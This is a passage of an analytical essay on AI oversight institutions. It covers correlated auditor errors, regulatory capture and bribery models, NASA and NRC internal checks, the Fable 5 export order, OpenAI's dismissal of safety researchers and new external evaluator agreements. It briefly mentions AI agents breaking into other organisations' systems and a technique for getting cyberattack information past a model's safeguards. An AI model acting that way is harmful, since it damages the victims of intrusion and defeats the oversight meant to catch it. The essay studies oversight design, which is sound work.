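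Suppose instead that one auditor with a different suite replaces the nine extra auditors. If this auditor also misses 98 models and the correlation between the two auditors' errors is 0.4, together they miss about 45. Two auditors with moderately different methods therefore do much better than ten with the same method, provided that a warning from either of the two is enough. Other decision rules would change the figures.

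As with the rival teams, a single regulator could run both suites itself and miss the same 45 models. The formula also doesn't set a minimum number of overseers. Getting two effective votes takes three overseers if the correlation between their errors is 0.1 and six if it is 0.4, and at 0.5 or above no number is enough. Separate ownership helps only if it makes errors less alike, and the results for AI judges from rival companies suggest that it may do little unless methods and evidence also differ.

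## Whether one organisation can contain all the checks

A single regulator can use several methods, so the need for diverse checks does not by itself justify separate institutions. Justifying them also requires showing that one organisation could not run all the checks, or would run them badly.

### The case for a single organisation

Insiders can usually see more than visitors. According to Mother Jones, three outside researchers investigating OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face attack had a total of six days on site and so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people. An employee can go back to the records every day and knows which engineer to ask about them.

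A single organisation can share scarce experts. Three teams in one agency can consult the same virologist, while three separate agencies may each need their own. The agency can have those teams compete to find faults, and its internal auditors can report to the board rather than to the managers they audit. It can also give every employee a formal right to challenge a decision.

### Dissent at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

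The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the country's nuclear power plants, has an elaborate system for internal challenges. Employees who disagree with a draft they are working on can formally refuse to concur. Once the agency has taken a position, they can file a differing professional opinion, anonymously if they wish. A panel, normally of three people, reviews the dispute and advises a senior manager, who decides. The employee can appeal and can ask the NRC to make the case public.

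There seems to be no published figure for how often these challenges change a decision. Harrison (2018), in *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, reviewed both procedures for the NRC and collected more than 400 concerns about them, but gave no such figure. The agency's tracking data confirmed the complaints about delay but contained no evidence on the others. The people Harrison interviewed widely agreed that the NRC would keep the procedures even if they never changed a decision, because it values giving staff a formal hearing.

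Even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret. The NRC (2014) says that an informal conversation is enough in the vast majority of cases, so most formal cases are those where talking has failed. If panels rejected nearly all of them, the original decisions might have been sound, or the panels might have been deferring to their colleagues.

The other evidence is fairly discouraging. In 2000 the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found long-standing weaknesses and little confidence that the procedures resolved professional differences. Eighteen years later, Harrison found that people who filed challenges worried mainly about whether the process worked, while the managers who decided them worried mainly about how long it took. He also warned that some employees might withhold valid objections for fear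 of the consequences.

A panel that sides with the dissenter may not change anything either. In April 2018 a panel confirmed errors that an employee had identified in a regional office's treatment of the Cooper nuclear plant. Almost four months later, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice* (2018) found no evidence that the office had corrected them. This is one case, described by a critic of the agency, so it is weak evidence of how often managers ignore a panel.

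### NASA's safety offices

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers decided they were unnecessary. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam did.

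NASA had many internal checks, including safety offices, readiness reviews before each flight and an anonymous reporting system. But the safety offices got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a commission recommended an independent safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA set up the office but did not give its head that authority, and safety work still depended on other programmes for funds. Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office, warned about this in 1990, and the board that investigated the loss of the shuttle Columbia found the same problem in 2003. The board also found that staff had trouble getting dissenting opinions to senior managers, despite the anonymous system.

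The board called for an independent Technical Engineering Authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and decide when to waive them. As NASA quotes the recommendation, the authority "should have no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". The board wanted the people who decided whether the shuttle was safe to be independent of the managers who had to launch it on time, but it did not ask for them to be moved outside NASA.

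Two of the board's models, the US Navy's reactor and submarine safety programmes, were also internal. Both keep technical authority and its funding separate from the managers who answer for cost and schedule. Naval Reactors, which the Navy runs jointly with the Department of Energy, had more than 5,500 reactor-years of experience without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years. If nobody offers a minority opinion, its managers are expected to do the critical examination themselves. So a large organisation can contain a strong check on its own work, at least if the checkers control their own funding and requirements.

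The third model was an outside body, the Aerospace Corporation, which verifies that US Air Force rockets are ready to launch. The board credited it with greatly reducing engineering errors and gave a failure rate of 2.9% for these launches, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The two groups may differ in other ways, though, so the outside check may not explain the whole gap.

An outside body can also miss the problem. Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. In 1996 the panel reviewed a contract that gave a private company much of the responsibility for shuttle safety, and concluded that the change had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, a team chartered by NASA itself warned that the agency's safety organisation was not independent enough.

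Still, NASA's record shows that internal checks last only as long as senior management supports them. Checks inside AI companies have the same weakness. In May 2024, OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, which worked on long-term risks, a year after announcing it, and in October it broke up its AGI Readiness team, as NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns* reported. The company may have had good reasons for both decisions, but it did not need anyone else's consent.

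### Two investigators who want opposite answers

Even a director who only wants the truth may struggle to get one investigator to look at both sides of a question. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic explanation, which *Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) restates and extends.

Suppose a regulator can tighten the limits on an AI model, loosen them or leave them alone. A change is justified if the evidence is all on one side, but the regulator leaves the limits alone if there is no evidence or if evidence on both sides cancels out. The regulator cannot base pay for gathering evidence on effort or on the evidence itself, because neither can be verified well enough for a contract, so it can only base pay on the decision.

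Suppose searching for evidence on either side takes $1,200 worth of effort and succeeds 40% of the time, independently of the other search. A single investigator earns a bonus if the limits change, which happens only when exactly one search succeeds. Searching one side gives a 40% chance of the bonus, and searching both gives a 48% chance. The second search adds only eight percentage points, so it is not worth the effort unless the bonus is at least $15,000. With a $15,000 bonus, the regulator would expect to pay $7,200 for $2,400 worth of effort.

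Even $15,000 will not work if the investigator sees the result of the first search before starting the second. An investigator who has just found a case for tightening the limits has nothing to gain from looking for a case for loosening them, and would lose the bonus by finding one. Paying more for leaving the limits alone doesn't solve this, because the investigator could earn that money without searching.

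Now suppose the regulator hires two investigators. It pays one only if it tightens the limits and the other only if it loosens them. Each wins if their own search succeeds and the other's fails, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A bonus of $5,000 is then worth $1,200 on average, just enough to cover the effort. The regulator gets both searches for an expected $2,400 instead of $7,200.

This depends on the regulator being able to commit to paying by outcome. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) drops that assumption in its model. The saving also shrinks if evidence arrives gradually. Beniers and colleagues point out that once one advocate finds something, the other can at best get a draw, and will stop searching unless it is also paid for a draw. Having the advocates search in turn costs less but takes longer.

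In the model, the two advocates can work for the same organisation. In one example from Beniers and colleagues, a spending ministry looks for reasons to raise its budget, the finance ministry looks for reasons to cut it, and the prime minister decides. All three belong to one government. An AI regulator could likewise assign two of its own teams to argue opposite sides.

But the model assumes that whoever sets the rewards wants the right decision. A company deciding whether to release its own AI model stands to gain from releasing it. It can appoint one team to argue for release and another to argue against, but if it promotes only members of the first team, the second will soon put less effort into its case.

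### Separate roles under one chief executive

*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proposes an AI governance scheme that runs into this difficulty. The scheme divides the handling of evidence among three groups. Producers, such as engineers, generate it. Verifiers, such as internal auditors, check it. Adjudicators, such as the board, set the standard of proof and settle conflicts. Srivastava and Sah divide authority this way to keep anyone from capturing the whole process, and they compare the scheme to financial audit.

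The division could prevent many honest mistakes, since engineers would no longer be the only people checking their own results. But every group in Srivastava and Sah's examples works inside the company that uses the AI system, and the engineers and auditors may both owe their jobs to the same chief executive. By contrast, an outside firm audits a public company's accounts. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that their framework doesn't deal with people who manipulate evidence, and that nobody has yet tested it against the results of real decisions. One possible safeguard they mention is verification by parties with no interest in keeping the system running, which could mean bringing in outsiders.

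### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The company and the researchers disagree about the reason for the dismissals.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the outside evaluator that examined the attack. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.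 Balesni says OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denies ever sharing the company's intellectual property.

OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, described a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had disclosed, and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. OpenAI also promised to keep working with outside assessors. Korbak had feared that it would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The agreement with METR that OpenAI announced in November counts against that fear, although it is narrower than METR had proposed.

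The public evidence is not enough to determine who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private, and any company with valuable secrets has to be able to punish real leaks. But OpenAI wrote the rules, investigated the alleged violations, judged them and chose how much to publish. Researchers who still work there cannot tell from its statement which conversations with an evaluator might get them fired, so they may talk to evaluators less, even if all three dismissals were justified. An independent employment tribunal could examine the evidence and rule on the dispute, which would provide an outside check on OpenAI as an employer without requiring the tribunal to test AI models.

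### When separate bodies do better

The argument that diverse checks require separate institutions needs a further premise, which is that checks within one organisation are not independent, because a single director can silence every team. How much this matters depends on how often directors do so.

Suppose a single published warning is enough to stop a release, and one regulator has three teams that each miss 10% of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, all three miss the same dangerous model only 0.1% of the time. But if the director suppresses warnings about 5% of dangerous models, about 5.1% get through, and adding teams cannot bring the figure below 5%.

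Suppose instead that two regulators have one team each, and each director independently suppresses warnings about 5% of dangerous models. Each regulator fails to warn the public about 14.5% of dangerous models, but both fail on only 2.1%. The pair therefore does better than the single regulator, with one team fewer. If directors suppress warnings only 1% of the time, however, the pair loses this advantage, failing to warn about 1.2% of dangerous models compared with 1.1% for the single regulator.

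Whether the right figure is 5% or 1% depends on what directors gain from silence, how likely they are to get caught, and what happens to employees who go public. It can't be derived from a theorem about verification. The case for separate institutions is therefore about incentives rather than logic, since a director could, without contradiction, pay for three rival teams and publish everything they find. Naval Reactors suggests that something close to this can last for decades.

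Separate ownership may not be enough, because the same calculation assumes that the two directors suppress warnings independently. If both regulators relied on the same developer for money or access, one threat from it could silence them both, and the public would be little safer than with one regulator.

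## Separation of powers and the risk of capture

The fear that a director may bury a warning belongs to a much older argument about political power, which runs as follows:

1. Any overseer may abuse its position or bend to the interests of those it oversees.
2. If there is only one overseer, nobody is able to correct it.
3. Separate overseers make capture more expensive or exposure more likely.
4. So several separate bodies should share the oversight.

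Montesquieu argued in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748) that experience shows people with power tend to abuse it, so power must check power. He wanted different people to make the laws, carry them out and judge disputes. James Madison considered how to design such a government in Federalist 51 (1788), an essay defending the proposed US constitution. He thought that written rules would not be enough to keep the branches apart. He wrote that "ambition must be made to counteract ambition", which meant giving each branch the legal means to resist the others and its officials a personal motive to do so.

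An AI regulator that writes the safety standard, applies it to models and hears the appeals holds the legislative, executive and judicial powers that Montesquieu wanted to keep separate. Giving the testing to another agency would not make that agency independent in Madison's sense if it got its budget from the regulator, as NASA's safety offices got theirs from the programmes they checked.

Other institutions can often correct a national regulator, even when it is the sole overseer. Courts can overturn its decisions, legislators can rewrite its powers, and an audit office can plant faulty models among those it tests. The premise that nobody can correct a sole overseer is far more plausible for a global AI authority, which would have no government above it.

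### How an industry captures its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the best-known account of capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Suppose a rule that keeps new firms out of a market is worth $200 million a year to one company and costs 200 million customers $1 each. The company will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, but hardly any customers will write a letter opposing it.

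On this account, a captured regulator may be strict, because a leading AI developer might welcome safety rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, has accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to bring about such rules.

A regulator can also come to share the industry's views because it depends on the industry's experts. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most of the researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them.

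Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Politics of Government Decision Making*, consider a regulator that may identify with its industry in this way. In their model, a public hearing gives watchdog groups a chance to change a proposed rule. This check is cheaper than a second regulator because the watchdogs need no power to license or forbid anything, but it depends on how well they supervise the regulator.

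### Regulators who each know half the story

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, modelled how separation can make capture harder. In the model, regulators are self-interested and will make a deal with the firm if they benefit. Splitting the tasks and the monitoring among several regulators leaves each with less scope for such deals.

In a simplified example, a company stands to earn 70 from releasing a model. One test checks for dangerous abilities and another for weak safeguards. If the government learns of one bad result, it allows the release but imposes restrictions that cost the company 10. If it learns of two, it stops the release and the company earns nothing.

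Suppose both results are bad. A single regulator that ran both tests knows that the company could lose everything, so it can demand a bribe of up to 70 to hide them. To keep the regulator honest, the government would have to offer it about 70 to report them.

Now suppose that each test belongs to a separate regulator, and that neither knows what the other found. A regulator with a bad result can't tell how much the company would pay to hide it. Hiding it saves the company only 10 if the other test went well, but 60 if the other regulator is about to report a bad result. The company will therefore pay 10 in both cases, but 60 only in the second. If both regulators ask for no more than the 10 that the company is sure to pay, the government can keep them honest with a reward of about 10 each, for a total of 20 instead of 70.

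The result depends heavily on the assumption about safe prices. Laffont and Martimort say that it survives changes in the firm's preferences and in the timing "as long as one insists on safe side-contracting offers". A greedy regulator might gamble by demanding 60 instead of 10. Even if a refusal exposed the regulator and left it with nothing, the higher demand would pay better whenever the chance of a second bad result was above one in six. In the example, the regulators must also name the price. The company knows both results, so if it could offer one regulator 11, it would save 60.

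The regulators must not share their findings with each other, either. Sharing helps them catch each other's honest mistakes, but it also lets a corrupt regulator work out how large a bribe it could demand for its silence.

Separation also has economic drawbacks. *Renegotiation design with multiple regulators* (Martimort, 1999) models two regulators that act in sequence. Compared with a single regulator, they leave the firm with less of the profit it earns from knowing things they don't. But they also reduce allocative efficiency, moving the firm's output further from the level that would be best for society. In AI, this could delay useful models or prevent their release.

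### The price of consent

The protection also depends on how many overseers must consent. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model is worth 100 to a firm, that an honest overseer would refuse to allow it, and that each of three overseers would sell its consent for 40. If all three must consent, the firm has to pay 120, which is more than the release is worth. If two consents are enough, it pays 80 and gains 20. If one is enough, the firm buys the cheapest, and adding overseers only gives it more sellers to choose from.

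Requiring every overseer's consent makes approval expensive to buy, but it also lets someone block a release cheaply by bribing a single overseer. Suppose a competitor would gain 60 if a perfectly safe model were never released. If all three overseers must consent, the competitor can buy one refusal for 40 and still come out 20 ahead.

| Consents needed, out of three | Cost of buying a release | Cost of buying a refusal |
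|---|---|---|
| Three | 120 | 40 |
| Two | 80 | 80 |
| One | 40 | 120 |

With three overseers, no approval rule stops both the firm, which will pay up to 100 to secure a release, and the competitor, which will pay up to 60 to block it. Four overseers are enough if a release requires three consents. At 40 per overseer, the firm would have to pay 120 for three consents and the competitor 80 for two refusals, which is more than either will pay.

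The number of overseers needed grows quickly with the stakes. If the release were worth 1,000, the firm could afford 25 consents, so it would take 26 overseers to make capture unprofitable. The stakes in AI are very large. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in its latest funding round before July 2026. Raising the price of each overseer's consent, for instance through job security and long prison sentences for bribery, may therefore prevent capture more effectively than adding overseers. At a price of 400 each, three overseers are enough again. But an auditor paid by the firm may have a price close to zero.

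### Necessity that depends on people

Suppose the goal is that no firm should profit from bribing officials to allow the release of a dangerous model. If each overseer can be bribed for 40 and the release is worth 100 to the firm, one overseer is too few. But the number needed depends on how large a bribe the officials would require. If each demanded 150, one would be enough, and if each accepted 1, even 99 would be too few.

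The argument from power is therefore a case of conditional necessity. Madison based the separation of powers on experience and human nature, whereas Spivack relies on a theorem. Madison remarked that if men were angels, no government would be necessary. His argument is structural in one sense, because he looked for safety in how offices are arranged rather than in finding better people to fill them. Someone who will accept a small risk of corruption in return for quicker or cheaper decisions can treat the argument as a prudential reason and weigh it against those benefits.

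### Dividing authority over AI

Several proposals apply this reasoning to AI. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a network of independent nonprofit laboratories to work on defences against dangerous AI, so that the world would not depend on a single laboratory that might fail or fall into the wrong hands. He has since focused more on the design of AI itself. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to build systems that make predictions without pursuing goals and could act as a check on AI agents.

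Hatheway's proposal is closer to oversight. In May 2026 the White House was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to plan the government's review of new models, and one option was to put intelligence agencies in charge of it. Hatheway objected that the companies would help design their own scrutiny. She proposed a network of research institutes at universities and nonprofits, with their own computing resources and stable funding from outside the industry. They would test models before and after release and publish the results. This would make problems more likely to come to light, but firms would not need the institutes' consent.

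In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) propose dividing power among four actors that would check one another within a federal structure: the people, the state, enterprises and AI systems. They argue that some AI systems now make consequential decisions and shape people's choices on such a scale that policy should treat them as centres of power, though they don't claim that AI systems are persons.

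Counting AI systems separately raises a problem of independence. A company that trains a model can usually retrain it, so a model meant to check its developer is no more independent than an employee the developer can dismiss. The model could still check the state or another company. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also limit their analysis to liberal democracies with market economies, which leaves out China, a leading developer of AI.

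Separation of powers may work less well for very capable AI. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of governance assume that those who govern and those who are governed are roughly equal in understanding. He imagines a superintelligent system with limited authority over people. Holding it accountable, contesting its decisions and shutting it down all require humans who can tell when something has gone wrong. If nobody can, these safeguards fail together, and many separate overseers would be no better placed than one. Madison's branches of government could restrain each other partly because politicians understand what other politicians are doing.

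### The case for one strong authority

Some people draw the opposite lesson from the dangers of AI. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that there may be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. If a small group could use such a technology to kill millions, dividing power among many governments would be dangerous, because one careless or hostile government could cause a disaster. Bostrom argued that such a world might need far stronger policing and effective global governance. He did not claim that the hypothesis was true, and he recognised that a tyrant could use such powers.

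Suppose that ten governments each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly allowing a dangerous model, and that approval by any one of them exposes the whole world. The chance that at least one allows it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, compared with 5% for a single authority with the same error rate. When any one overseer's consent is enough, as in the last row of the table, adding overseers reduces protection, and developers can look for the most lenient one.

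*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes a single international project that would be the only body allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member states would ban such work everywhere else. That would close the gap between lenient and strict governments, but anyone who captured the consortium would control the most powerful technology in the world, with no rival to restrain them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, expresses a similar fear about the United States in his newsletter essay *What Should Be Done* (2026). He thinks bad outcomes are much more likely if only a very narrow group has access to frontier AI, because that group would probably be people who are already powerful.

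The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Bostrom's argument requires rules that no government can opt out of, and Madison's requires that no one person can control the decision. An international body could meet both conditions if its rules bound every country and several independent panels had to agree before it approved a model. This body would risk deadlock, and its members would still have to prevent one powerful state from controlling all the panels.

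### The restriction of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government withdrew a leading AI model worldwide within a few days of its release. Anthropic had released the model, Claude Fable 5, on 9 June as a version of its Mythos 5 model with added safeguards against hacking. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company as saying that the government had tested Fable and approved its release. Nolan summarises press reports that Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then warned senior officials that his researchers had got restricted information about cyberattacks out of the model.

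On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The think tank R Street Institute noted that people do not state their nationality when they register. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

Officials gave several reasons. In his letter to the company, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Sacks said that a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards and that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the administration acted reluctantly after the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau,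 later told a House committee that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic disputed the danger. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that had exposed a few minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It adds that Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the concern. Anthropic had a commercial interest in minimizing the problem, and it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

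The government had published no standard against which outsiders could judge the order. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and research director of Lawfare, called the order a "standardless export letter" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Ball, whose essay carries a notice that it does not represent the views of OpenAI, wrote that even the administration did not seem to know how a developer could win approval. Lutnick's letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later. It cited a rule about military intelligence but did not explain which military uses the models made possible, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The government had good reason to keep the method of bypassing the safeguards secret, but it could have published its criteria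 without revealing that method.

The officials who took part in the decision all served one president, as the rival teams serve one director. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, citing a Politico report, names the treasury secretary, the national cyber director and the White House chief of staff among those who met to discuss the model. When a company applies for an export licence, the State, Defense and Energy departments also review the application. But Kessler told the committee that a letter of this kind does not need their formal approval, and that there had been no interagency review.

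Kessler said that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is also part of the Commerce Department. According to Ball, the centre's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos appeared. If so, the separation between testing models and deciding about them was mainly formal.

The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had promised to address the security risks and to work with the government on standards for future models. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) pointed out that neither side said what had changed technically. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Anthropic fixed a serious flaw or the government overreacted to a small one. They also can't rule out that the government acted on a grudge. The Pentagon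 had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year for refusing to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. This uncertainty also hurts an honest government, because it cannot show that it acted well.

Secrecy may also make oversight harder in future. Ben Murphy, a non-resident fellow at the Institute for Progress think tank, said in a published comment to Nolan's readers that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models.

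A second regulator is one possible remedy, but requiring its consent could have delayed a justified order as easily as it stopped a bad one. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process, which a single regulator could follow. Amodei had proposed dividing the functions in an essay published earlier that month. Outside assessors would examine a model, and the government could block it based on their findings, with protections against political favouritism.

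Other institutions did respond to the order. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and at the House hearing in July the committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, objected to making policy through private letters, but by then the restrictions were gone. A source familiar with Anthropic said that officials had given the company 90 minutes to withdraw its model, and no court or legislature works at that speed. The premise that nobody can correct a sole overseer is more convincing if it means that nobody can do so in time to make a difference.

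People abroad had even less influence. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals in his country had been using Fable 5 when it became unavailable. Their patients cannot vote in American elections. A single global authority would have the same power to cut off access in every country, though it might at least give each country a vote.

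## Independent audit of AI developers

A company that pays its own auditor rarely needs a bribe to influence the audit, because the auditor knows the company can hire someone else next year. It is usually hard to tell how much this distorts audits, because outsiders don't know what the auditor should have found. Four economists found a way to measure the distortion in the Indian state of Gujarat.

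### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat required many factories to submit environmental audits, and each factory chose its auditor and paid the fee. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They divided 473 factories at random into two groups. One group carried on as before. For the other, they changed the system in four ways:

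1. A random draw, and not the factory, decided which auditor went where.
2. A central fund paid the auditors.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust in the air). Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The false readings tended to sit just below the limit, which suggests that auditors were making up numbers, not just measuring badly. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit. Factories also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

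Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. So Gujarat could get more truthful reports from the same firms by changing their incentives.

The experiment made all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It would also be harder to copy in AI. An engineer can check a doubtful reading by testing the same chimney again with a probe, but nobody can directly measure how likely a model is to deceive its developer. Models with planted faults could partly make up for this.

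The reform matters to the argument about plurality because it used so few extra auditors. Each factory still had one auditor at a time, and the engineers revisited only a sample. Requiring every factory to hire two auditors of its own choice would have looked more plural but might have achieved much less.

### Auditor shopping

More auditors can make audits worse. Companies that issue bonds usually pay an agency to rate how likely they are to repay. Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated this business, until Fitch became a serious competitor. Fitch gained market share faster in some industries than in others, and *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn, 2011) used this difference to study the effect of competition. Where Fitch's share grew, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond yields less closely and predicted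 defaults less accurately.

This evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat, because nobody assigned Fitch to industries at random. Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang (2015) later found that the link disappeared once they controlled for lasting differences between industries. Han Xia (2014) studied another newcomer, Egan-Jones, which charges investors rather than the companies it rates. After Egan-Jones began to cover a company, Standard & Poor's ratings of that company became more informative. If Becker and Milbourn are right and Xia is too, the effect of a new rater depends heavily on who pays it.

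Shopping for a favourable verdict can do harm even when every auditor is honest. Suppose that each auditor wrongly clears a dangerous model 10% of the time, and that their errors are independent. A developer that commissions five confidential audits and publishes only the most favourable has a 41% chance of getting a dangerous model cleared (1 − 0.9⁵). If it has to publish all five, and one unfavourable report stops the release, the chance falls to 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. A rule that developers must register each audit before it begins and publish every result would therefore be more useful than several extra auditors.

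### The agreements of late 2026

Until recently, outside evaluation of AI mostly meant testing a model shortly before its release. OpenAI has given outside groups early versions of its models since GPT-4. In a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR also examined the company's reasoning, using unredacted internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR still had to assume that many of those answers were given in good faith, so a developer determined to mislead it could probably have done so.

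Demand for closer inspection grew after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems over the summer. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

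The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Under it, a company should "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (quoted in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). This wording does not specify who pays the auditor, how much it may see or whom it reports to. The companies and their evaluators have had to settle these questions by contract.

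Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Reuters reported the main terms of Anthropic's agreement, and Mowshowitz and Mother Jones described most of OpenAI's.

| Assessor and company | Remit | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
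| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Material for four agreed claims, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, after redaction of confidential material |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and possibly a test of monitoring | Samples of saved model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
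| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems, not further defined | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved | Findings, after redaction |

### Who pays

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic and OpenAI give it access to their models and let it use them for free. METR can therefore criticise a developer without losing a fee, though an offended developer could still withhold the access or free use that METR needs.

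Other evaluators have closer ties to the developers they assess. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and Tom's Guide points out that the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer while doing other significant business with it. The partnership may be worth much more to Accenture than the audit fee, and a harsh report could put it at risk.

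Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. The company will help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence. But a firm that a client recently considered buying is an odd choice of auditor, even if its methods are good.

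A central fund, like the one in Gujarat, would avoid most of these problems. Each developer could pay a levy in proportion to its spending on training, and the fund could pay the evaluators. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need "a viable business model", and a levy would give them one that doesn't depend on pleasing the companies they assess.

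### Who chooses

Anthropic and OpenAI each picked their own evaluators. According to Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI in many cases also approves each member of the assessor's team. A company has a legitimate reason to screen people who will handle its secrets, but the same power lets it reject a researcher who has embarrassed it before, and outsiders may not be able to tell why someone was rejected.

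Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that the company admits the parallel is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave.

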